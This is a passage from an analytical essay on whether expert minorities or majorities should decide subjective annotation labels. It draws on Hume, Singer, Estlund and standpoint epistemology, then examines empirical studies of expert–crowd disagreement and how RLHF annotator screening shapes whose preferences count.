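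## What entitles a group to settle a subjective question

Counting satisfied users gives someone who has never thought about clothes the same weight as someone who has studied them for thirty years. An expert might object that many users are happy with a bad answer only because they haven't learned to see what is wrong with it. Philosophers have long argued about whether some people are better judges of subjective questions than others, and whether the better judges may decide for everyone else.

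### Hume's true judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume begins *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) with two beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who looks or reads, so no one's feeling about a poem can be false. The other is that calling the minor poet John Ogilby Milton's equal would seem as absurd as claiming that a molehill is as high as a mountain.

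Hume's solution is that human minds are similar enough for certain qualities to please nearly everyone, but few people are in a fit state to respond to them, just as a man with a fever can't judge flavours. A true judge has five traits:

- **Delicacy:** she notices small qualities even when they are mixed with others.
- **Practice:** she has long experience of the art and examines a work more than once.
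- **Comparison:** she knows enough works of different quality to say how good each one is.
- **Freedom from prejudice:** she sets aside friendships, grudges and the habits of her own time, and takes the viewpoint of the audience for whom the artist made the work.
- **Good sense:** she understands how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose.

Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges. He doesn't explain why it has to be joint, but it is probably because every judge has personal leanings. If judges of different temperaments all admire a work, its qualities explain their agreement better than anyone's leanings do. Galgut (2012), in *Hume's Aesthetic Standard*, compares Hume's judges to those in certain common-law traditions, where courts build up the law case by case.

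By this reasoning, agreement within an expert cluster is weak evidence of good taste, because the model grouped its members because they gave similar answers. A verdict closer to Hume's would require the most careful annotators from every cluster to agree.

Hume doesn't expect true judges to agree on everything. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one critic prefers the sublime where another prefers tenderness. Hume calls such differences blameless and says that no standard can settle them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics*, scholars dispute how much true judges can disagree. Some read them as ideal figures who never disagree, and others as real people with unavoidable preferences.

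Real experts can reject the wrong options on a partly subjective question, but they can't choose among the correct ones, which is the choice the organiser has to make. If the experts are instead ideal figures, every question may have a single best answer, but the organiser can't recruit them.

### The circularity objection

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

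The key proves that the two men noticed more than the others did. But Windsor (2023) points out in *Not Circular* that the story doesn't link tasting leather to judging how good the wine is. Similarly, testing how well annotators see fabrics doesn't link that ability to judging how good the fabrics are.

Critics have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle at this point. He seems to define good art as whatever true judges approve, while the only way to recognise a judge with delicate taste is to see whether she approves good art. Windsor thinks Hume can escape the circle through what scholars call the test of time:

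1. Some works, such as Homer's poems, have pleased people in many countries for many centuries. This identifies them as good without relying on any particular group of critics.
2. By studying these works, people can find general rules about which qualities please and which displease.
3. Someone who can point out such qualities where others miss them, and show that an accepted rule covers the case, gives evidence of delicate taste.
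4. People with this ability can then judge works that are too new or too complicated for the rules alone.

The test of time is not very reliable. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and recovered his reputation only in the early twentieth, so for more than two centuries the test would have given a different, and perhaps wrong, result. Windsor also notes that Hume's examples of lasting greatness come from a narrow classical Western tradition, which is poor evidence of what pleases everyone.

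Annotators mostly judge things too new to have passed any such test, such as a social media post or a chatbot's reply. But Hume also observes that many people who miss a beauty enjoy it once someone points it out. An organiser could use this by asking strict and lenient fashion judges to explain their answers to each other. If many lenient judges changed their minds and few strict ones did, the strict judges would probably be seeing something the others had missed. John Stuart Mill proposed a similar test in *Utilitarianism* (1861), ranking one pleasure above another if nearly everyone who had experienced both preferred the first.

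The organiser would have to hide which group was supposed to be the experts, since people often defer to reputation. Even then, the stricter judges might just be better at arguing.

Another objection is that calling someone a person of "good sense" already praises her, so Hume must explain why his five traits make for good judgement. He answers that everyone values them. Windsor doubts that they suit every art. Some dance music may be best appreciated by people who are intoxicated, and the critic Clement Greenberg refused to study a painting at length before reaching a verdict. Windsor suggests that there may be several "worlds" of taste, each with its own standard and its own marks of a good judge. Experts would then have the authority to correct only people who share their standard.

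### Why anyone should care what the judges enjoy

Suppose an organiser finds the true judges and they all agree. Jerrold Levinson asked in *Hume's Standard of Taste* (2002) why this should matter to someone who is happy with what she already likes. If she enjoys plain raincoats, the preference of people with trained eyes for something else seems to be a fact about those people that gives her no reason to change.

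According to Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, Levinson's answer is that ideal critics can fully appreciate the masterpieces that have stood the test of time, so their preferences are a guide to the most rewarding experiences art can offer. Someone who learned to see as they do would get more out of art, which gives her a reason to care what they think.

Levinson's argument gives people a reason to train their taste, but a label doesn't provide that training. If a shopping site ranks clothes by expert opinion, a customer with ordinary taste sees clothes the experts would enjoy, and she may never come to enjoy them herself. The argument fits a museum guide or a design course better than a search engine.

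We also can't be certain what a particular person would enjoy after training. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that people's characters and life stories shape their responses to art, so we are unlikely to know how an ideal version of ourselves would respond. Levinson himself worries that if everyone acquired the same perfect taste, people would lose the individual preferences that partly make them who they are. He replies that ideal critics could still have different favourites among equally great works. Riggle is not convinced that this would be enough to give each critic a distinctive taste.

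### Moral expertise

Annotators also judge whether a post is hateful or a reply is cruel, and people often think that others can be wrong about such questions. Peter Singer argues in *Moral Experts* (1972) that some people are better placed than others to answer moral questions. Working out what we ought to do takes information, time and careful reasoning. A moral philosopher has practice in spotting bad arguments, understands moral concepts, and can work full-time on problems that others have to fit around their jobs. Singer concludes that someone with these advantages should reach a sound view more often than someone without them.

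The usual objection to deferring to moral experts is that nobody can check who they are. We can judge doctors by whether their patients recover, but no comparable outcome shows who is right when two people disagree about whether a lie was justified. If a layperson picks the expert whose conclusions she already finds convincing, she is relying on her own moral judgement, and the expert adds little. If she picks by reputation, she is relying on other people who couldn't check either.

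A defender of moral expertise can point to indirect signs of it. An expert should know the relevant facts, avoid contradictions, and give the same answer when irrelevant details change. Researchers can test for the last sign without knowing which answers are right.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked more than 300 professional philosophers, and larger groups of other academics and non-academics, to judge pairs of moral dilemmas in different orders. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person in front of it. People tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly if they have just read about pushing someone.

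The order of the dilemmas affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the other groups. It also influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards, although many of them had presumably taught these dilemmas to students. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported that encouraging philosophers to stop and think did not reduce the effect, and that those who claimed expertise on these issues were just as susceptible.

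These experiments count against the idea that philosophical training makes people's judgements of hard cases more stable. Philosophers' judgements could still be better than other people's, since there was no answer key and one group can be as unstable as another but closer to the truth on average. The dilemmas also supplied all the facts, so the experiments didn't test the advantage of knowing more about a situation. The method may be more useful to an annotation project than the result, because an organiser could vary the order of questions at random and see whose answers change, although stable answers wouldn't prove expertise.

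### What an expert minority could know

How much a minority could know about a moral question depends on what makes the answer correct. Suppose 30% of annotators find a joke about wheelchair users demeaning and 70% find it harmless.

If moral realism is true, the joke is demeaning or harmless regardless of what anyone thinks of it. The 30% could be right even if discussion would never persuade the others. Realism therefore leaves the most room for an expert minority, but makes it hard to tell experts from people who are confidently wrong.

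On a response-dependent view, the joke is demeaning if suitable people would find it demeaning under suitable conditions, much as an object is red if it looks red to people with normal eyesight in daylight. The 30% might know how the other annotators would react if those annotators understood more about wheelchair users' lives. An organiser can partly test this by giving the others that information and asking them again. But someone has to decide which people are suitable. The minority may be right by definition if suitable people are those with a special sensitivity, but if they are ordinary people who know the facts, the minority's view matters as a prediction of how those people would judge the joke.

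In *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, Sayre-McCord (2009) rejects a reading he calls tempting, which puts a fully informed, unprejudiced observer at the centre of Hume's moral theory. The disagreement matters here because an organiser can survey informed people but not an ideal observer.

For a relativist, the joke is demeaning by some communities' standards and harmless by others', and no standard is correct for everyone. Some annotators may still be experts on their own community's standard, like the Aguaruna informants who knew the local names for manioc. But on this view nobody can be an expert on which community's standard to use, because no fact settles that question. A relativist organiser therefore has to choose between groups on other grounds, such as who will live with the decision.

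Under all three views, the minority can know ordinary facts that the majority doesn't, for example, that a phrase in the joke is a common taunt. An organiser can therefore check whether the annotators disagree about such facts before considering the nature of morality.

### Being right and being in charge

Even if the experts were known to be right, it wouldn't follow that they should decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund imagines replying to a would-be ruler who knows best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, a competent patient can refuse a treatment even if the doctor knows it would work best.

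Estlund grants that some people know more about politics than others. But he argues that authority over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Education is an obvious test of expertise, but educated people may share unidentified biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good.

Majority rule avoids ranking people. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way to choose between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one changed vote break a tie. If everyone affected has equal standing, May's result is a good reason to count their answers equally.

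But that argument supports a vote on each question, and the majority-cluster strategy doesn't include one. The strategy also doesn't treat all annotators alike. If the clusters stay fixed and a member of the largest one swaps answers with someone outside it, the label can change even though the totals for yes and no stay the same. Majority rule is also easier to accept when people who lose one vote can win the next, but under this strategy, annotators outside the largest cluster lose whenever they disagree with it.

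Equal standing may not mean equal votes when some people have much more at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On that principle, wheelchair users' judgments of the joke might get extra weight, whether or not they understand it better than others.

Supporters of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, reply that equal votes need a justification too, since people who lose a vote never agreed to be ruled by the majority either. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. A defendant could rightly reject the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks people have a similar complaint when an ignorant electorate imposes laws on them.

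Juries can also support the other side. Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that Estlund thinks people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. On this view, competence is a minimum requirement. An organiser could apply this by removing annotators who fail questions with only one right answer and counting everyone else equally. This would address much of Brennan's complaint about ignorance without letting the highest-scoring group decide every question.

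Authority matters more for some labels than for others. Estlund's question is pressing when a moderation system uses hate speech labels to delete posts or suspend accounts, because whoever chose the labels has power over people who may never have agreed to it. The question barely arises when an image search mislabels a raincoat, since a user can scroll past the mistake.

### Knowledge from experience

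People who have lived with a harm may know things about it that others don't. Standpoint epistemology, the study of how social position affects what people know, develops this idea. Coyne draws on it to argue that outsiders often can't foresee how a decision will harm a group, so an organiser who wants to detect harms needs annotators from many groups.

Suppose only 5% of the population would recognise a particular phrase as a threat. If an organiser picks three annotators at random, there is an 86% chance that none of them will recognise it. The chance that at least two will, enough to win a majority vote, is 0.7%. Hiring a perfectly representative crowd hardly helps, because the annotators who understand the phrase will still lose almost every vote. The organiser has to recruit people who know about such threats and give their answers extra weight.

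Fleisig and colleagues argue that projects often hide this kind of expertise by confusing two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense. But if she belongs to the affected community and knows the context, she may be right, and the average may reflect the other annotators' prejudice. They also report that organisers rarely recruit people for their lived experience, so disagreement based on that experience easily looks like poor work.

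Some of this knowledge can be shared. Fleisig and colleagues cite Sap and colleagues' finding that annotators judge posts differently when they know the author's probable race or dialect. If everyone could learn what the phrase means, experience would no longer be a reason to favour one group's answer. Other knowledge may be harder to pass on, such as how it feels to get the same "harmless" joke every week. People who bear the harm also have a stake in the decision, and they would keep that stake even if others learned everything they know.

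People with similar experiences still disagree. Two wheelchair users may hear the same joke and only one may mind. Fleisig and colleagues note that demographic differences explain only part of the disagreement between annotators. In one study of hate speech, race, social media use and opinions about whether toxic content is a problem were important for predicting how people would disagree, but gender and education were not. We can therefore only roughly infer someone's experiences from her group, or her conclusions from her experiences.

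People can learn from experience and still disagree, just as doctors disagree and still know more medicine than their patients. But when members of the affected group disagree, asking them can't settle a label by itself. If 60% of wheelchair users find the joke harmless and 40% find it demeaning, the organiser faces the original choice again within the group. Taking the majority answer could discard the answers of the people who have suffered most from such jokes. Asking the annotators for reasons would help, because one person can point out a threat that the others then recognise, which she couldn't do with only a yes or no.

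### Three roles for annotators

Philosophical arguments about experts and majorities apply to a dataset only if its annotators are doing the job assumed in those arguments. Coyne distinguishes three jobs that annotators may do in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of AI outputs to adjust an AI system's behaviour.

Annotators may apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers took this approach with InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. They wrote that they were aligning it to "our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If this is the annotators' job, the designers can overrule any answer they dislike.

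Annotators may instead provide evidence, either of a fact or of what a community thinks. Ignoring that evidence is irrational, even if designers are free to do it. Coyne thinks annotators had this role in a 2022 Anthropic project, where researchers mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

Finally, annotators may have authority to decide on behalf of the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions, correct or not, give designers a reason to act. A lone annotator has no such authority, but a group might acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the company agrees to be guided by them.

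The first two columns of the table follow Coyne, and the last applies the distinction to the choice between groups of annotators.

| Annotators' job | Whom to recruit | Whose answer to use |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | The group closest to the designers, whatever its size |
| Give evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | The expert group, if there is independent evidence of its accuracy |
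| Give evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | The share giving each answer, or the most common answer if there can be only one label |
| Exercise authority for the public | A random, representative sample | Usually the majority's answer to each question |

The expert-cluster strategy is suited only to finding facts, and its expertise score is not the independent evidence which that requires. The majority-cluster strategy roughly measures a community's views, but with enough annotators, counting the answers to each question would usually measure them more directly. When only three people judge each picture, the largest cluster's answer may be a better estimate of what most people think than a count of those three answers, provided that the cluster contains most of the annotators.

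Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, similarly argue that when users need to agree with a system's results, as with toxicity filters, the labels should represent those users' preferences. They also show that annotators can agree with one another without representing anyone's preferences. In their example, researchers at UCLA defined television violence so precisely that the people classifying programmes agreed closely. They put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The classifiers had followed the definition faithfully, but few viewers would have accepted the result.

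Problems also arise when a project mixes the jobs. If a company removes annotators who disagree with its staff and then presents the labels as the public's view, it keeps control while appearing to share responsibility. Vague instructions, such as to check that a reply is "harmless", also cause confusion, because one annotator may apply company policy, another her own conscience, and a third her guess at what most people think. A clustering model could classify these readings of the task as different moral standards, and the organiser would then be choosing between groups that had answered different questions.

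Coyne recommends splitting up what annotators judge and assigning each part to suitable people. Those with medical knowledge can check whether a dose is correct, a community can show what it finds offensive, and a company can choose its chatbot's tone. Coyne favours giving authority to the public on politically controversial topics, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, even though there is a fact about who won. Someone who thinks a chatbot should simply tell the truth would give this question to people who know the facts.

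That disagreement is about which job the annotators should do, so their answers can't resolve it. Coyne suggests using the same three options to resolve conflicts between the parts, letting designers, evidence or the public determine how much each part counts. But someone must first pick one of those options, and at present that is usually the company that pays for the labels.

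## Where expert minorities and majorities disagree in real labelled data

Several researchers have given experts and other annotators the same items and measured how often the two groups disagree. The results depend a lot on who counts as an expert, and few of the studies had an independent way to tell which group was right.

### Hate speech and the people it targets

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared how experts (feminist and anti-racism activists) and amateurs (workers on a crowdsourcing platform) labelled 6,909 tweets that might be racist or sexist. The amateurs were more likely to call a tweet hate speech. Perhaps the activists recognised irony or reclaimed slurs that the amateurs took literally, or perhaps they kept the term for more serious cases. We can't tell which from this comparison, because no independent evidence showed which tweets were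 hateful.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) treat the people a text targets as the relevant experts, because those people bear the harm and usually know most about it. Their data came from an earlier project in which five annotators rated each online comment from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive). The researchers built a system that predicts which group a comment targets, then predicts how annotators from that group would rate it. Its average error in predicting the group's mean rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators.

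The ratings of targeted groups follow a pattern, but ratings based on a shared misunderstanding would too. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein measure prediction error, not how often the targeted group's answer would have changed a label, so an organiser can't tell from their results how many labels depend on whom she asks.

She would also have to work out whom to ask. On 100 comments that the researchers checked by hand, the system named exactly the right target groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. Members of a group didn't always agree either, and the system predicted the disagreement among them less accurately than the disagreement among annotators in general, partly because it had less data about them.

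Some groups are missing from the data. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites evidence that older adults can have different views on ageing from crowd workers, most of whom are younger. If no older adult rates a joke about ageing, the annotators may all agree, and the organiser will have no sign that anyone would object.

### Majority, minority and expert labels for sexism

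Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, examined how labels change with the rule for choosing them. One of their two datasets has 20,000 Gab and Reddit posts. Three annotators judged whether each post was sexist, and an expert settled disagreements. Pandya and colleagues compared the expert-settled label with the majority label and with the "minority label", the one that the fewest annotators chose. When all three annotators agreed, their shared answer counted as both the majority and the minority label.

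The majority label matched the label the expert settled on for 96.6% of posts, and the minority label matched it for 85.1%. Both figures include the posts on which nobody disagreed, where the choice of rule makes no difference. On a contested yes-or-no question, the expert has to side with either the two annotators who agree or the one who dissents, so the two percentages would add up to 100 if every post were contested. They add up to 181.7, which means that about 82% of the posts were unanimous, assuming that the expert left unanimous labels alone. On the other 18%, the expert sided with the majority about four times in five and overruled it on the rest, roughly 670 posts.

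The expert overruled the majority in both directions. Pandya and colleagues conclude that using expert opinion labels more posts as sexist, but their figures for this dataset don't support that. The majority called 24.4% of posts sexist and the expert 24.3%. The two rules gave different labels to about one post in thirty, but these differences nearly cancel out in the totals, so the totals alone make the rules look interchangeable.

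The rules differed more when annotators had to choose among 11 categories of sexism, with the majority and expert labels matching 84.4% of the time. Pandya and colleagues focused on five categories that are harder to recognise and often more harmful, including threats, dehumanisation and backhanded compliments. These made up 26% of minority labels, 12% of expert labels and 11% of majority labels. The researchers take this as a sign that dissenters notice subtle sexism that others miss.

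Another explanation is that the minority rule picks out mistakes. An annotator who clicks on the wrong category may well land on a rare one, and a colleague is unlikely to make the same mistake on the same post. Rare categories would then be more common among minority labels even if no dissenter had noticed anything the others missed. The small difference between the expert and the majority is also unreliable, because in the test data the majority used these five categories more often than the expert did.

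Pandya and colleagues' second dataset has about 5,700 tweets, each judged by five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. To find out how many dissents were mistakes, they sampled 100 contested posts from each dataset. An expert counted a disagreement as valid if someone could explain and justify the minority's label, and as noise if it seemed arbitrary. The expert judged 76% of the sampled disagreements about the Gab and Reddit posts to be valid, and 69% of those about the tweets.

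The test is easy to pass, since a resourceful reader can find some justification for most labels. In the Gab and Reddit data, most valid disagreements arose because annotators could pick only one category when several fitted. A post can dehumanise women and also contain a slur, so either label would be right. Because these questions are partly subjective, a valid minority label doesn't mean that the majority made a mistake.

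In other studies, the "experts" are the people who designed the task. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), five crowd annotators and three experts, who were the paper's authors, labelled 498 online discussion threads. Comparing the two groups shows how well the crowd applies the authors' definition. This is useful if the annotators' job is to extend the designers' judgement, but it can't show whether the definition is good. The authors also settled their differences by discussion and majority vote, so their final label doesn't show where they disagreed.

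### What outreach workers saw in Chicago tweets

The best evidence that some annotators knew more than others comes from *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019), a study of gang-related tweets. The study used 1,851 tweets with images from 173 users connected to a young gang member in Chicago. Four people marked each tweet for aggression, loss and substance use. Two were local experts recommended by a violence-prevention organisation: a young man from the community and a woman who did outreach work there. The other two were social work students who had studied local gang rivalries, spent a week observing users on Twitter and practised on 100 posts.

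The researchers interviewed the experts about 60 of the roughly 600 disagreements. One expert had labelled a picture of a handmade card "loss" because she recognised it as the kind people make in prison and send home. Both experts recognised a set of drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed. They knew that pointing a gang's hand sign upwards shows membership and pointing it downwards shows disrespect. The students had missed such details despite their training.

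But the experts' labels were not always better. They admitted to sometimes picking the wrong code by accident, and their agreement varied by question. The table gives correlations between labels, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

| Labels compared | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| One expert with the other | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
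| Students' merged labels with experts' merged labels | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The experts were clearly more consistent than the students only on aggression, where the students hardly agreed with each other. That fits the interviews, because someone who can't read the hand signs has to guess whether a picture is hostile. On loss, the students agreed with each other more than the experts did, perhaps because the students had all had the same training. The two groups' merged labels were very similar on loss and substance use, so an organiser who needed only those labels would have gained little on most tweets by hiring the experts.

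Patton and colleagues deliberately treated the experts' knowledge as the standard and didn't check their explanations against another source. Some explanations would be easy to check, such as whether the rappers in the drawing had died. Others were inferences, such as that a house with a queue outside was a place for selling drugs. The experts were probably right about the house, but a photograph of a queue isn't enough to prove it.

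### Experts and crowdworkers comparing AI replies

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between two AI replies to the same request, each labelled by two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field, and the project used 227 annotators in total. Annotators could prefer either reply or declare a tie.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured how often experts and crowdworkers disagreed. Each group had only two people, so many comparisons had no majority. Depending on how Jha broke ties, the groups named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

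Chance could produce similar figures even if experts and crowdworkers judged replies the same way. Suppose that on every comparison, each expert or crowdworker has a 65% chance of giving one label, a 25% chance of giving another and a 10% chance of giving the third. Two people would then agree about half the time, as often as the MultiPref experts did. Among comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the pairs would still give different labels about a quarter of the time. If the most likely label favoured one reply, the pairs would pick opposite winners in 3% of all such comparisons when a tie was the second most likely label, and in 22% when a win for the other reply was.

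Real comparisons vary in difficulty, which would make chance disagreements between unanimous pairs somewhat rarer. A better test would use all the comparisons on which the four annotators split two against two. There are three ways to divide four people into pairs, so if expertise made no difference, the two experts would oppose the two crowdworkers in a third of these splits. Jha's figures imply that this happened about 680 times, so there should be about 1,360 splits with one expert and one crowdworker on each side. Jha doesn't report the actual number. If it is much lower than 1,360, the experts judge differently from the crowdworkers.

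A second dataset, MT-Bench, has votes from the benchmark's authors and from experts they recruited. On 246 items where neither group was divided, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and named opposite winners on 8.5%. Both groups could claim expertise, yet they differed at least as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers. The tasks differed, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they give some reason to doubt that every disagreement between experts and crowdworkers reflects a difference in knowledge.

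Annotators can disagree with themselves when the format of the question changes. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of AI replies in two ways. In one task, they chose the better reply or said they had no preference. In the other, they rated each reply separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers worked out a preference from the ratings. The same student's two preferences matched only 60% of the time, and on 12% of pairs the student favoured one reply in the first task and the other reply in the second. Two different students who did the direct comparison agreed 59% of the time, so changing the format altered the answers about as much as changing the person did.

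The behaviour of AI judges, language models that researchers use in place of human annotators, is better evidence of a real difference between the MultiPref groups. Jha had three of them judge a sample of 2,500 comparisons. If experts and crowdworkers were interchangeable, a judge should agree equally often with both, but all three agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The gaps shrank under the analysis Jha had chosen beforehand, and two were no longer clearly different from zero.

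Such a gap could mean that the experts applied a different standard, or that their labels were noisier and harder for anyone to match. Jha expected that, if noise were the cause, the most consistent judge would have the largest gap. That judge had the smallest, so Jha withdrew the noise explanation and left the cause open. With only three judges, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

Jha ranked six AI models by the experts' labels and then by the crowdworkers', and the order was the same because disagreements on single comparisons mostly cancelled out. Switching groups still typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points. Jha estimates that shifts of this size would change the order in 86% of cases if ten models were spread over the same range. A system that learns from each label separately can't rely on disagreements cancelling out.

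### When experts disagree with each other

The two MultiPref experts gave different labels on 50.1% of comparisons. For those comparisons, anyone who wants the expert answer would have to choose between the two experts, and couldn't use a graduate degree to decide because both have one.

Researchers who judge summaries also disagree with each other. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite earlier studies in which crowdworkers' ratings of summaries did not correlate with those of linguistically trained experts, a result often taken as a reason to rely on experts. They also describe a project in which researchers compared pairs of AI-written summaries and agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, where guessing would have given 50%. If every pair had one better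 summary and errors were independent, 65% agreement would mean that each researcher picked the better one about 77% of the time.

When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Colleagues may have pointed out things they had missed, such as a false claim in a summary. They may also have settled on a common standard or deferred to whoever argued best. An organiser could distinguish these explanations by recording why each person changed their mind and asking a second panel to discuss the same summaries separately. Panels that had corrected the same errors should reach the same answers, while panels that had only negotiated a standard might reach different ones.

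Some experts may be unable to explain their standards at all. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts gave AI-written business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. Three of the experts were researchers in language technology and six worked in the IT industry. Without any adjustment, the model exactly matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time. No method the team tried matched any expert more than 46% of the time.

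They also adjusted the model using descriptions of each expert. Adding the expert's own account of her criteria to a description of her background made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgement depends partly on knowledge that people can't put into words. They also note that the experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some may have been rationalising. A small language model may also be bad at applying written criteria, in which case the result is weak evidence about the experts. The study had no lay annotators, so we can't tell from it whether experts vary more or less than other people.

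None of this proves that experts form clusters, because careless or inconsistent experts would disagree too. MultiPref is poorly suited to testing for clusters, since two annotators had, on average, only about 2.4 comparisons in common.

If experts do form clusters, the expert-cluster strategy can also choose an answer that only half the experts support. Suppose that 20 of 100 annotators are experts, and that ten of them judge as the 80 laypeople do while the other ten share a different standard. Clustering by answers produces one group of 90 and one of 10. The small group consists entirely of experts, so even with a perfect measure of expertise it has the higher average, and its answer becomes the label. The other ten experts lose their influence because the laypeople in their cluster lower its average.

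This problem would remain even if most experts agreed with the laypeople. If 15 experts were in the large cluster and 5 formed their own, the strategy would follow the 5. An organiser should therefore check what the experts in the other clusters think before treating a small cluster's answer as the expert view.

### Knowing more or judging differently

The best evidence that a minority knew more is a specific, checkable fact that others missed. The Chicago experts often had such facts. For example, once a student learns who the drawn faces are, she has a new reason to mark the tweet as loss.

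Some disagreements about sexism also have a checkable answer. Pandya and colleagues describe a tweet that quotes someone telling women to be happy about catcalls, followed by a sarcastic reply in capital letters. An annotator who thinks the tweet's author agrees with the quotation has misread the tweet, however many others do the same. But when annotators disagree about whether it is sexist to compare women to delicate flowers, they have usually all understood the compliment. Those who object may have heard such remarks used to keep women out of certain jobs, and they could explain this to the others. If the others understood the explanation and still saw no harm in the comparison, the two groups would be disagreeing about standards.

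For AI outputs, what a disagreement between experts and crowdworkers means depends on which quality they are judging. Anyone with enough time can check whether a summary contains a claim that isn't in the original article. Whether it picked out the most important points depends on what the reader wanted to know, so experts and crowdworkers may both be right about different readers. A single overall preference combines these judgements, so a label that reverses when experts replace crowdworkers could reflect a disagreement about either one.

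MultiPref's data could help separate disagreements about facts from differences in taste, because its annotators also recorded which reply was more truthful, more helpful and less harmful. A researcher could take the comparisons on which experts and crowdworkers disagreed about truthfulness and look up the disputed claims. If the experts were usually right, that would be a reason to give their judgments more weight on similar factual questions. Giving more weight to their preferences about tone or length would need a different justification.

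## How training on human preferences treats an expert minority

Developers who train an AI system on comparisons like those in MultiPref may never decide whether the experts or the crowdworkers should prevail. They put all the comparisons through a standard procedure, and the result depends on who took part and how the procedure counts their answers. OpenAI set out an early version in its paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022):

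1. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good replies, and trained a language model to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine AI replies to the same request. Each ranking of K replies yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so nine replies give 36.
3. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which of two replies a contractor would prefer. The reward model gives each reply a single score.
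4. OpenAI adjusted the language model so that it wrote high-scoring replies more often.

Nobody picks a group at any of these steps, but each step can favour one.

### Recruiting and screening annotators

OpenAI chose its contractors with a test of how well they spotted harmful replies and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) names agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as two standard criteria for screening.

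Screening annotators by their agreement with each other favours the largest group. If developers screen by agreement with experts instead, they favour whoever they regard as experts, which at OpenAI meant the researchers themselves. An applicant whose standard differs from the researchers' on a fifth of the test questions, and who follows her own standard 90% of the time, would match the researchers' answers 74% of the time. She would fall just short of the 75% that OpenAI tended to require, regardless of whether she knew more or less than the researchers.

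Screening annotators doesn't necessarily make them agree more. The screened InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a group from the same vendors who took no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. People who are sensitive to many groups' preferences may have more to disagree about.

The earlier paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) shows how often hired annotators can disagree with the people who design the task. When choosing the best of four texts, the authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the hired annotators only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Guessing would have given 25%. The paper warns against using the same annotators to test the finished system, because a good result would show only that the system has learned to please them. Annotators who outvoted the experts during training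 will probably approve of the result too.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

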